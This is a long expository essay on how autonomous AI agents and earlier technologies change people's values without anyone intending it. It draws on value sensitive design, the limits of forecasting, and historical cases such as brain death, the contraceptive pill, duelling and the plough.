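# Unforeseen effects of autonomous agents on the values of the people they affect

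## What the question means: values, agents and unforeseen effects

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, mostly without waiting for a person to approve them. It can answer mail, plan a week or deal with other agents on its owner's behalf. Technologies have often changed what people care about without anyone planning it. Philosophers of technology study such episodes as techno-moral change, meaning a change in a society's moral beliefs and practices that technology partly causes. Agents may come to have such effects, both on their users and on non-users who live among them.

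Suppose a woman hands her correspondence and planning to an agent. It keeps track of birthdays, proposes dates for dinner and writes the letter when a friend's father dies. She reads its drafts for a few weeks and then stops. The letters are kind and the friends write back. Six years later she still has all her friends, but she no longer thinks a person ought to keep up her friendships herself. The firm that built the agent wanted to save her time. Neither the firm nor the friends nor the woman herself intended to change what she cared about.

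### What a value is

Whether her values have changed or she has simply found a convenience depends on what a value is. *Value Sensitive Design*, in which Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe a design method of that name, defines a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Psychologists more often use a definition by Schwartz and Bilsky, which van de Poel sets out in *Understanding value change* (2022). Under that definition, a value is a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations, guides choices and judgements, and has a rank among the person's other values. In short, a value is what someone considers worth pursuing or protecting, and it is more general and more stable than a preference for one option over another.

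That last clause separates a value from a preference. The woman may prefer spending an evening reading to spending it writing letters, but this is little evidence of what she thinks worthwhile. A norm prescribes an action ("answer a letter of condolence yourself"), whereas a value marks something as good without specifying what to do about it.

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), building on the American philosopher John Dewey, illustrate the difference between a value and a single moral judgement with an example in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*. Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. Her first impulse is to eat them all, but she holds back because she values sharing. On reflection, she decides that three slices for her and one for Bob is fair, since he is less hungry. This is a single moral judgement. If Jane keeps finding that fairness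 means sharing in proportion to need, for other goods too, and other people reach the same view, the general value of justice has changed.

By this standard, the woman made a single judgement when she left the first birthday card to her agent. Her values have changed only if, across situations, she now gives less weight to keeping up friendships herself, including when she has the time and no agent is available. Taking the agent away for a month would be a fair test. If she gladly went back to writing letters, her habits had changed but probably not her values. Requiring stability also rules out some apparent value changes in the laboratory. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model for at most ten minutes shifted people's stated priorities toward personal focus, but the shift had receded by the next task.

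Values can also belong to a group, and individual and collective values may not change together. Van de Poel borrows the idea of pluralistic ignorance from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which everyone in a group follows a norm they privately reject because they believe the others approve of it. He thinks the same can happen with values. The woman's friends might all have stopped minding letters written by agents, while each still believes the others would be hurt. The social value of writing in person would then last for some time after the personal values behind it had gone.

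*Not a Good Fix*, a paper on the philosophy of value change, distinguishes a change in values from a change in people's convictions about them. An agent could plausibly alter the woman's convictions rather than the values themselves, so her new view of friendship does not settle whether friendship has become less worth tending. Van de Poel argues that explaining such a change and judging it are largely independent tasks, so one can trace how she came to her new view without deciding whether the change was objectionable.

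### Kinds of value change

In a short article on technology design, van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, proposed a taxonomy of value change. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, with van de Poel among them, give five kinds and an example of each:

- A new value emerges. Sustainability once played no part in the design of energy technology, and it became a core value there in the wake of the energy transition.
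- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. People valued health long before wind turbines, but it became a concern in turbine design only when studies linked the noise to nuisance and health problems among neighbours.
- Values change in priority. Car designers at first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and have gradually given more weight to cyclists and pedestrians.
- A value changes in meaning. People used to understand privacy largely in terms of space, as in a room of one's own, and now commonly understand it in terms of data.
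- The specification of a value changes, meaning its translation into concrete requirements. The European Union outlawed battery cages, so that housing for animals had to meet new rules, although animal welfare need not have become more important to anyone.

Neither the turbine case nor the cage case requires a change in what anybody cares about. People learned a fact in the turbine case, and lawmakers changed a requirement in the cage case. Both kinds of change matter a great deal to an engineer, but an agent that changes people's values would do so in one of the remaining ways: people acquire a new value, give an old one more or less weight, or come to understand an old one differently.

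The woman's case could be a change of priority or a change of meaning. If friendship matters less to her than it used to, she may well admit it. If "keeping in touch" has come to mean that messages go back and forth, whoever writes them, she will deny having changed and point out that she has not missed a birthday in six years. A questionnaire about how important friendship is to her would probably detect the change of priority but miss the change of meaning.

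Scholars disagree about whether new values ever appear. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, which he takes to be universal, and only their relative importance can change. Van de Poel and Kudina count sustainability as a new value of the twentieth century, though they trace the word to German forestry in 1713 and the worry behind it to Plato. They also concede that the European "right to be forgotten" could count as a new value, an adjusted old one, or an old one newly applied to the internet. Much seems to depend on how finely one distinguishes values, and a dispute over whether some change introduces a "new" value may have no deep answer.

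### Agents and the people they affect

Umbrello and De Bellis (2018), in *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents*, describe systems that take in information about their surroundings, decide and act, in highly variable situations and with less and less human supervision. Their examples include self-driving vehicles and care robots, and they expect people to give agents complete control over some activities. A chatbot produces text that a person reads and may ignore, whereas the woman's agent sends the letter. Most experiments on AI and human values have used chatbots and writing assistants, so applying their results to agents requires further argument.

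An agent of this kind also builds and acts on a user model, a picture of the person's preferences and values. Over time, the user model can become less accurate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which presents a mathematical model and not an experiment, represents the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them as separate quantities. In that model, an estimate that updates slowly becomes out of date. The woman's agent might keep writing to her friends as she would have written six years earlier.

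Autonomous agents affect people other than their users. Design researchers distinguish direct from indirect stakeholders, and *About VSD*, the value sensitive design group's own summary of its method, lists this distinction among its basic ideas. Indirect stakeholders never operate the system but feel its effects. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles that Google introduced in 2013, shows how much they can matter. As van de Poel and Kudina recount, Google paid close attention to the wearer's privacy, which it took to mean control over one's own data. People near a wearer, in a gym locker room or on a date, had not bought the device or agreed to its use, and they could not tell whether it was recording. They began to work out other understandings of privacy, such as the ordinary courtesy of leaving strangers alone in public.

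The woman's friends are in the same position, since they meet only her agent and never chose to. One of them may begin to suspect that a machine could have written any warm letter, and so come to care less about all letters, including those that people still write by hand. The effect could then reach someone who writes to that friend, even if no one in that person's own circle uses an agent.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

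An effect is unintended if nobody aimed at it, unforeseen if nobody anticipated it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have anticipated it with the knowledge then available. Apart from lucky guesses, unforeseeable effects are also unforeseen, and unforeseen effects are also unintended, because people cannot aim at a result they have not thought of. But an unintended effect may have been foreseen, and an unforeseen effect may have been foreseeable. Much of the argument about who should answer for an effect concerns these two cases.

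Suppose the maker of the woman's agent runs a survey before release, concludes that customers will put less thought into their friendships, and sells the product anyway because it saves time. The effect is unintended, but the firm foresaw it, so calling it an accident would be misleading.

The unease around Google Glass looks different. Google's emphasis on the wearer suggests, but does not prove, that the company had not anticipated how bystanders would react. Yet the reaction was foreseeable in principle. Van der Weij and colleagues note that people felt the intrusion during small-scale experimental use, even when the device collected no information.

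The permanence of online records is the hardest of these cases to classify. Van de Poel and Kudina describe an early enthusiasm for remembering everything, followed by consequences they call unforeseen, such as a teacher losing a job over an old Facebook photograph that showed alcohol bottles. The European right to be forgotten followed in 2014, after some twenty years of active internet use. A British statute of 1974 already allowed some criminal convictions to lapse after a period of rehabilitation, so the general worry about old records was foreseeable. It was much harder to guess that a search engine would put a felony in the first line of results about a person. Whether an effect is foreseeable thus depends on how specifically it is described. A designer may be able to anticipate that some value will come under strain without being able to tell how people will respond.

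There are reasons to expect unforeseen effects even when people are careful. Van de Poel stresses that changes in a society's values often result from many individual actions, each of which makes sense to the person acting, and that these people may not have intended or foreseen the combined effect. For example, thousands of users may each have good reasons to hand over their correspondence to an agent, but none of them decides how much people in their town will value a letter afterwards. Van der Weij and colleagues add that some of the relevant information and experience may become available only after a technology is in use in society. If so, even careful study before release would leave some effects unforeseen.

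### A design method and its fixed values

Since the 1990s, designers have had a systematic way of attending to values, called value sensitive design. In the words of Friedman, Kahn and Borning, it accounts for human values "in a principled and comprehensive manner throughout the design process". Designers find out early what stakeholders care about and build it into the technology. Umbrello and De Bellis describe three kinds of investigation that inform one another. In conceptual investigation, designers identify who has a stake in the technology and which values are involved. In empirical investigation, they study how people actually behave. For example, some users who want control over web cookies click past the prompt that offers it. In technical investigation, they examine which features of the technology support or hinder a value.

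Umbrello and De Bellis applied the method to intelligent agents, using the example of a robot that helps an elderly person through the day. The designers may at first believe that the robot should ask permission before every small task, then find that the requests frustrate people more than they help, and reconsider what the robot is for.

According to van der Weij and colleagues, the method tends to assume that designers can establish the relevant values and their meaning at one point in the process, and that these then stay fixed. This is a little unfair to some practitioners. Umbrello and De Bellis say that the method is meant to predict emerging values, and *Value-Sensitive Design of Potable Water Reuse* (2025) describes values as contested, plural and open to interpretation. But people may disagree about values without those values changing over time, and predictions that designers make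 before release may be wrong. Van de Poel complained more specifically in 2018 that the literature had paid little attention to how values may change while people adopt and use a system.

According to De Wildt and Schweizer's *Exploring value change*, one consequence of value change is a mismatch between the values designers built into a technology and those people now hold. Much of the later work responds to this mismatch, for instance with designs that remain adjustable. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) goes further and charts the change itself, focusing on the event during which it happens.

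People complain when a system doesn't match their values, but if the system has helped change those values, there may be no mismatch left to notice. The elderly person in Umbrello and De Bellis's example finds the robot's constant requests tiresome, so the designers remove most of them. After two years of being helped without being asked, she may no longer care much whether the robot or her nurses ask her. If so, she would say she was content when the designers interviewed her again, and they would take her answer as confirmation that they had read her values correctly at the start.

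## How far the long-run effects of a technology can be foreseen

The designers of the care robot could find out what two years of unrequested help do to a person only by letting two years pass. By then nurses and relatives would have arranged their days around the robot, and its manufacturer would have a product to protect. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is cheap to change, but nobody knows much about its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

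Van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, derives Collingridge's dilemma from two assumptions: technology brings novelty that nobody can fully anticipate, and its development is often hard to govern, partly because organisations and economic interests grow up around it. Updating an autonomous agent does not restore what people used to expect of one another, even though the agent looks easy to control because its maker can update it overnight. If the firm in the earlier example started requiring the woman to read every draft, she would probably find this a nuisance after six years, and a rival firm would be glad to have her.

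The dilemma also rests on the assumption that people will recognise a bad effect once they see it. The elderly person with the care robot might not, because her values would have changed by then.

### The argument for strong unpredictability

Collingridge's dilemma says only that early knowledge is hard to get. A sceptic could go further and hold that nobody can foresee, before release, what an agent will do to people's values over several decades. The argument would run roughly like this:

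1. People discover the important uses of a technology only after adopting it.
2. Their responses depend on their values, and using the technology alters those values.
3. A forecast that people hear about changes what they do.
4. A system that learns goes on changing after release, so forecasters study a different system from the one people will live with.
5. Therefore nobody can foresee the system's long-run effects on values.

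The history of the telephone gives mixed support to the claim about uses. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked back with colleagues at what people had expected of the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. Journalists and reformers predicted that it would defeat crime, though neither its developers nor experts in law enforcement did. But Alexander Graham Bell correctly foresaw its main use as early as 1878, when he wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company and described wires running from houses and shops to a central office that could connect them. Pool and his colleagues found very little serious analysis of the telephone's social effects by journalists, historians or social scientists. That is weak evidence that the effects were unforeseeable, because hardly anyone seems to have tried to foresee them.

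The claim about values describes a feedback loop, and some feedback loops are predictable. Suppose a forecaster misjudges by 1% how much people care about writing their own letters. If the interaction between use and values multiplies that error by 0.8 each year, almost none of it remains after twenty years. If it multiplies the error by 1.3 each year, the error grows 190-fold over the same period and the forecast is worthless. The sceptic must therefore show not only that a loop exists but that it amplifies small differences, which may be true of some values and false of others.

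Forecasts change behaviour, but this does not make prediction impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can allow for its own influence if people's reaction to it is known and has no sudden jumps. Suppose that 60% of the users in a town would stop writing to their friends if nobody published a forecast, and that every ten points in a published forecast would lower that share by two points, because some users would feel ashamed to stop. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, since only 48% would stop, but a forecast of 50% would be right, because 60 minus a fifth of 50 is 50. In practice nobody knows the reaction so exactly. Forecasts are also hard to score, because if a firm redesigns its product in response to a warning, the warning will look like a bad forecast.

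Testing before release reveals less about the long-run effects of agents that learn than about those of most earlier technologies. A wind turbine in its tenth year is more or less the machine that the engineers tested. But once an agent has spent six years adjusting its user model to one woman, a trial with a thousand strangers before release would cover little of what it has become. Still, its maker decides whether it learns, what it learns from, and how often a new version replaces the old one. Forecasters can infer something about its long-run effects from those choices, even without knowing what it will have learned.

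Together, the four premises make it implausible that anyone could predict exactly how a change in values will come about, though none of them makes long-run foresight impossible in principle.

### Paths and classes of effect

Consider one route by which agents might alter what a town thinks of friendship. Most people hand their correspondence to an agent. They stop reading the drafts. Their friends begin to suspect that a machine wrote any warm letter. The friends come to care less about letters of every kind. Finally, people no longer think that one ought to keep up one's friendships oneself. If a forecaster has a 0.8 probability of being right about each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of being right about all five is

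0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A forecaster who is good at predicting each step will still be wrong about the whole path about two times in three. With ten such steps, the chance of being right about the whole path falls to 11%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If a single underlying fact decided all five steps, the forecaster would be right about all of them or none, and the chance of getting the whole path right would be 80%. If the forecaster never got more than one step wrong, the chance could be zero. Real cases probably fall between these extremes. For example, people may stop reading drafts for the same reasons that later make them indifferent to letters, which would push the figure above 33%.

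A forecaster can predict a general kind of effect without knowing which route will lead to it, so such a forecast is more likely to be correct than one that specifies the route. Suppose three independent routes could each lead people to give less weight to personally keeping up their friendships, each with a probability of 0.33. A forecast of that result is wrong only if all three routes fail, so its probability of being correct is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

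A forecast of a class of effects is less informative than a forecast of a specific effect, and a forecaster can always make it more probable by making it vaguer. "Agents will affect friendship in some way" is nearly certain but no use to a designer. A useful class must be narrow enough that somebody knows what to look for. "Users will put less of their own effort into friendships" is narrow enough, because a researcher could measure effort before and after people start using an agent, and a designer could try a version that requires more of it.

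### Forecasting track records

How well people forecast depends heavily on what they forecast and how strictly their forecasts are scored. The most relevant study is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specific expertise was not related at all. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that an technology's effects on values will be harder to forecast than the technology.

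Later studies mostly scored forecasts of the technology itself. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. Judges rated fewer than half of them good and timely forecasts, although about 80% of those in computers and communication met that standard.

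Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, obtained better results. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army took part in the scoring, and between four and ten of them marked each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as entirely true if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and qualified the kind of system it described, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. The mean score was 0.76. Statements about information, such as sensing and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and statements about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

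The forecasts scored higher when they were judged by direction instead of by finished system. For 72 of the 81 statements (89%), the forecaster had at least picked a line of research that had made significant progress and was still attracting investment. The higher score shows the advantage of forecasting a class, and it comes from real forecasts, though the people who reported it also judged which statements qualified.

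There are several reasons not to apply the 0.76 accuracy figure to forecasts about values. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to score, such as one about the "growing role of information", and reworded hedged forecasts as definite ones. They did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they consider a serious gap. They deliberately scored only whether a technology existed, not how widely people had adopted it or what it had done to them. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, which restates the result for a NATO audience, Kott and Perconti (2025) put accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

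A forecaster can be right that something will happen but badly wrong about when. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti summarise, checked whether predicted events had happened close to the predicted year, allowing an error of 30% of the forecast's length. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39% met this standard, compared with only 14% of longer ones. Even when a forecast is a single number, deciding whether it was accurate takes some judgement. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 prediction that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion.

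Forecasts stated as probabilities avoid some of this trouble. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, revisited forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The participants estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for border changes and secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

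The researchers used the Brier score, which is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers also scored two mechanical rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country a probability equal to the true frequency of change for the period, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

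| Question | Experts | Non-experts | "No change" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

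Accuracy fell with time, but some remained after 25 years. Expertise made no difference on borders, but the experts did clearly better than the others on nuclear status. The experts had given an average probability of 72% to outcomes that occurred within 25 years and 9% to those that did not.

I would be a mistake to read much more into so small a study. </br>

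## How earlier technologies changed moral views

Some technologies have already changed moral views, and for a few of them there are records of what people expected at the time. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) classify these changes by how a technology causes people's beliefs about what is good or obligatory to change. They distinguish six mechanisms, without claiming that the list is complete. Two work through people's decisions, three through their relationships and one through their perception.

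### Six mechanisms

A technology can change people's options. When telephones were wired to the wall, people who left the house couldn't be reached and needed no excuse for missing a call. A mobile phone makes its owner reachable almost anywhere, so she may have to justify not answering. A technology can also change the effort, money or risk a choice involves. A girl in a strict religious community could once break its rules among friends without much danger. Now that her friends carry cameras, any of them could record and share what she did, and the community could punish her.

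Other technologies let people form new relationships. Modern transport allows a gay teenager in a conservative village to move to a city with a large gay community. According to Danaher and Sætra, such wider contact commonly leads people to apply their moral standards to distant strangers as well. It can also lead people to search longer for an ideal partner and feel more regret over relationships they might have had.

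Technology can also change expectations within existing relationships, and the washing machine is a disputed example. The economist Jeremy Greenwood found that household machines greatly reduced the time women spent on housework, which made a career outside the home possible and eventually expected. Shehan and Moras argue instead that people began to expect cleaner clothes and women ended up doing more washing. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between the two accounts. In both, the machine changed what people expected of women, but a forecaster who had correctly identified this mechanism would still not have known which way expectations would change.

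A technology can also alter the balance of power. Stephen Barley, an industrial sociologist, studied American car dealers before and after customers could buy by phone and internet. In the showroom, salespeople had often lied and invented reasons for customers to sign that day. Once customers could compare prices and hang up, the salespeople bargained more honestly. This is good evidence that their conduct changed, but weaker evidence that their values did, since they may have become more honest only because they could no longer get away with lying.

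Finally, a technology can change how people perceive a situation. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound pictures present the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient, and so make expecting a child partly a matter of choosing whether to have it. The effect depends on what the parents already believe. Someone who thinks of the foetus as an unborn child will probably feel that the picture confirms this, while someone else may see a medical condition to prevent.

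The smartphone changes moral views through all six mechanisms at once. Several technologies can also push the same value in one direction. The internet, camera phones, social media and machine learning have all put pressure on privacy.

### The mechanical ventilator and brain death

*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* recounts how artificial ventilation halved the death rate during a polio outbreak in Copenhagen in 1952. Doctors used ventilation to keep polio patients breathing, but it also changed how people could die. Until then, the brain died within minutes when the heart and lungs stopped, and breathing stopped when the brain did. A ventilator can keep oxygen flowing and the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, and nobody knew how to classify a patient in that state.

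*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) quotes the neurologist C. Miller Fisher as saying of the comatose patients he described in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII what to do, and he replied that defining death was a matter for doctors. One American newspaper concluded that doctors had the right to do everything possible for such a patient, and another concluded that they could withdraw treatment. In 1959 two French physicians, Mollaret and Goulon, named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

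The law still used the old criterion. In a 1958 Arkansas Supreme Court case, a husband had died in a car accident and his wife had died 17 days later without waking. A petitioner claimed that they had died at the same time. The court refused to hear evidence for this because "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

Organ transplants made it more urgent to decide when a person is dead. When Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, his team switched off the donor's ventilator, waited for her heart to stop and then waited five more minutes before a medical examiner pronounced her dead, according to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*. Barnard did not rely on the state of her brain. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage,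 about twenty hours after he reached the hospital. His family had not consented, and they sued. The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead (Clinton, 2025, *Defining Death Anew*).

In August 1968, while the legal position was still uncertain, the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The committee gave two reasons. Comatose patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and obsolete criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. Its procedure had several steps:

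- The patient shows no awareness of even intensely painful stimuli.
- Doctors watch for at least an hour and see no spontaneous movement or breathing. If the patient is on a ventilator, they turn it off for three minutes to see whether he tries to breathe.
- The reflexes are absent, and the pupils are wide and do not respond to light.
- A flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirms the diagnosis where the equipment is available.
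- Doctors repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs.

The committee said that doctors were to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was legally still alive.

The committee anticipated that doctors might seem to have an interest in the organs, and advised that nobody involved in a later transplant should declare the death. It predicted that the new criterion would solve some problems and ease others, and doctors did adopt it widely. *Death pluralism* reports that at least 83 countries have protocols for determining death this way. The committee also thought that no new legislation would be necessary unless great controversy arose and doctors could not agree. But Kansas passed a statute only two years later, at the request of a transplant programme. Other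 states followed, and in 1981 a national body published a model law that is now in force in 37 states. Drafters began work on a revision in 2020 but gave up in 2023 because they could not agree.

The committee most clearly underestimated the dispute about what death is. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* says this dispute began almost immediately after the committee published its criteria, and attributes it to the lack of a worked-out concept of death behind them. In the 1970s some critics held that only the physical destruction of the whole brain counted as death. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought that the permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even in a patient who still breathed. The loss of all brain function, including that of the brain stem, became the legal standard, largely because most people could accept it.

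Scholars also disagree about the motive for the new criterion. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* treats brain death as a means of increasing the supply of organs, though it also cites Wijdicks, who concluded that transplantation was not the main reason. The committee's text lists transplantation second among its reasons, which fits either view. In 1976 an American court gave hospitals and families another source of relief when it ruled in the Quinlan case that a patient's surrogate could have life-sustaining treatment stopped. Doctors no longer had to declare a patient dead before turning off the machine, but transplant surgeons still needed the new criterion.

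### How concepts carry an effect further

Danaher and Sætra classify the ventilator as a change in options because it let doctors maintain a body whose brain had stopped. The EEG also changed what doctors could perceive. But these effects do not fully explain why surgical practice changed when it did. Barnard could have removed the donor's heart while it was still beating. He waited for it to stop because there was not yet an accepted definition of death under which removing a beating heart would not be killing.

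*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) makes a similar criticism in a reply to Danaher and Sætra, arguing that a technology's moral effects reach people through the concepts they use to describe it. For example, the rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead did not change in the 1960s, but the concept of brain death changed which patients counted as dead. Surgeons could then take organs from patients the rule had seemed to protect.

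Their reply distinguishes three versions of the claim that moral change works through concepts. On the weak version, it often does, but not always. For instance, smartphone owners might come to expect quick replies to messages without putting the expectation into a rule. On the moderate version, moral change always works through concepts, so the expectation of quick replies counts as a moral change only when people start to speak of a duty to reply. On the strong version, the concepts themselves must also change, as "ownership" might if people extended it to objects in virtual worlds.

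Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find the moderate version plausible, though their argument needs only the weak one. The weak version seems safer because the moderate one by definition excludes changes that people don't put into words, which observers may be most likely to miss. For example, the woman whose agent writes her letters may never say whether anyone has a duty to write in person.

A concept used in debates about one technology can also influence moral views about a later one. "Reproductive autonomy" became prominent in legal debates about contraception and abortion. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, advocates applied the same idea to same-sex couples, single parents and carriers of genetic disease who wanted children. A forecaster who studied only IVF would have missed part of the reason for its moral effects. An established concept can instead keep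 moral views from changing. If people continue to reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings, they have a reason not to give robots the standing of persons, however lifelike the robots become.

### The contraceptive pill and sexual morality

The pill, unlike the ventilator, came partly from people who wanted to change morality. The American campaigner Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921. In the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped to pay for the hormone research that produced the pill, and American regulators approved it in 1960. According to *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), the activists behind modern contraception hoped that women would be free to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, that there would be fewer abortions, and that attitudes to sexuality and the roles of the sexes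 would change.

Contraception changed moral views of sex outside marriage mainly by lowering the risk of pregnancy, which had been one of several reasons for the taboo. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut this risk from more than 85% a year to less than 5%. Sex before marriage became more common, and people gradually stopped treating it as shameful. The share of Americans who judged it "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s. The earlier figure dates from about ten years after the pill was approved, so the comparison doesn't measure opinion before the pill.

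Danaher and Sætra use the term second-order effects for cases where a technology changes moral decisions in one domain and this leads to changes in another. Their example comes from the economist Marina Adshade. As the taboo on sex before marriage weakened, some unmarried couples had sex without contraception, and others used contraception that failed. More of them had children, and the stigma of having a child outside marriage weakened as well.

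Better contraception could lead to more unplanned pregnancies if it also weakened the taboo against sex outside marriage. Suppose that before the pill, only 50 of 1,000 unmarried couples have sex, all without contraception. With an 85% annual risk of pregnancy, they have about 42 pregnancies a year. Now suppose that the taboo weakens and 600 couples have sex, of whom 540 use the pill and 60 use nothing. The pill users have 27 pregnancies (5% of 540) and the others have 51 (85% of 60), for a total of 78. The numbers of couples are invented, but they show how a technology can make an act much safer for each user and still make the outcome it is meant to prevent more common.

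One traditional argument against homosexuality held that sex is legitimate only if it could produce a child. This argument lost much of its force once most heterosexual couples used contraception, and some scholars think that this helped make homosexuality more widely accepted. The pill also affected careers. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues report that the proportion of women studying law and medicine rose steeply soon after unmarried women could get the pill, and that people married later, including those who did not use it.

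Sanger's movement therefore foresaw the direct effect and worked for it. Danaher and Sætra describe Adshade's result as unanticipated, and Hopster and colleagues give the change in views of homosexuality as an example of an unintended effect. They also mention the complaint that the pill, which the movement wanted in order to free women, often left them with sole responsibility for contraception.

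### Differential disruption

The contraceptive pill troubled different groups in different ways. American adolescents had to consider their views on casual sex. Some doctors doubted that prescribing it counted as medicine, since healthy women took it for social reasons. Many Catholics softened their views on it during the 1960s, but senior clergy did not. Black women had reason to distrust birth control programmes because of a history of white control and coercion, but some also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

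Nickel and colleagues call this pattern differential disruption. By disruption they mean that people become unsure which values apply to their situation, or how, and have to work out an answer with others. Who becomes unsure, and about what, depends on people's position in society and on features of the technology, such as who controls it and what expertise it requires. With the ventilator, doctors had to decide, and there is no sign that patients could ask for it. Many couples who used the home pregnancy tests of the late 1970s were glad to know the result before their doctor did, while a laboratory practitioner called for legislation against "potentially dangerous kits".

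The philosopher Robert Baker gives a different account, in which a moral revolution requires dissidents who set out to change morality. Sanger fits this description well, but Fisher does not, since he just did not know what to call his patients.

In all three cases that Nickel and colleagues studied, the record of uncertainty begins well after the technology was introduced, sometimes several years later. The further people are from using the technology, the more often the record shows them holding fixed positions rather than trying to work out what to do. People who are affected by a technology but don't use it may therefore appear in the record mainly as supporters or opponents, even if their values are changing.

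Nickel and colleagues also point out that some moral change happens without disruption. This is a problem for techno-moral scenarios, the imagined futures that some researchers write to anticipate moral controversies. The woman with the letter-writing agent was never perplexed, and no controversy would have drawn attention to her.

### How much of the change technology caused

Hopster and colleagues compared four episodes, involving the pill, duelling, meat and the plough, to find out what technology contributes to large moral changes. They call each episode a technomoral revolution, meaning a radical change in a society's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy part. They leave open whether any of the four was moral progress.

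In Britain, pistols replaced swords in gentlemen's duels during the eighteenth century. Few people outside the aristocracy had the years of training that a sword required, but a pistol required much less, so businessmen and tradesmen could duel too. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that duelling stopped conferring honour partly because the middle class had taken it up, and Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made this possible. They acknowledge that the historian Robert Shoemaker disagrees. He found that the great majority of duellists in the London records he studied remained gentlemen, and he thinks duelling declined because ideals of honour became gentler and people could defend their reputations in other ways, such as through the courts and newspapers.

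Technology's effect on moral views about meat is still unfolding. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, and hidden cameras have since exposed it. More than 62% of Americans think that animals deserve some protection or rights, yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Meat substitutes might change what people eat by making it easier to act on beliefs they already hold.

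The plough provides the best causal evidence. Men and women tend to share the work of hoe farming fairly evenly, whereas ploughing requires upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare. In 2013 the economists Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that societies with a tradition of ploughing now have less equal gender norms and fewer women in paid work, in parliament and among firm owners. The differences were small, but they remained after the economists allowed for income, religion, family structure and many other factors, and when they used the land's suitability for ploughing in place of actual ploughing. They used suitability because soil affects which tool farmers adopt but presumably has little other influence on what people think of women.

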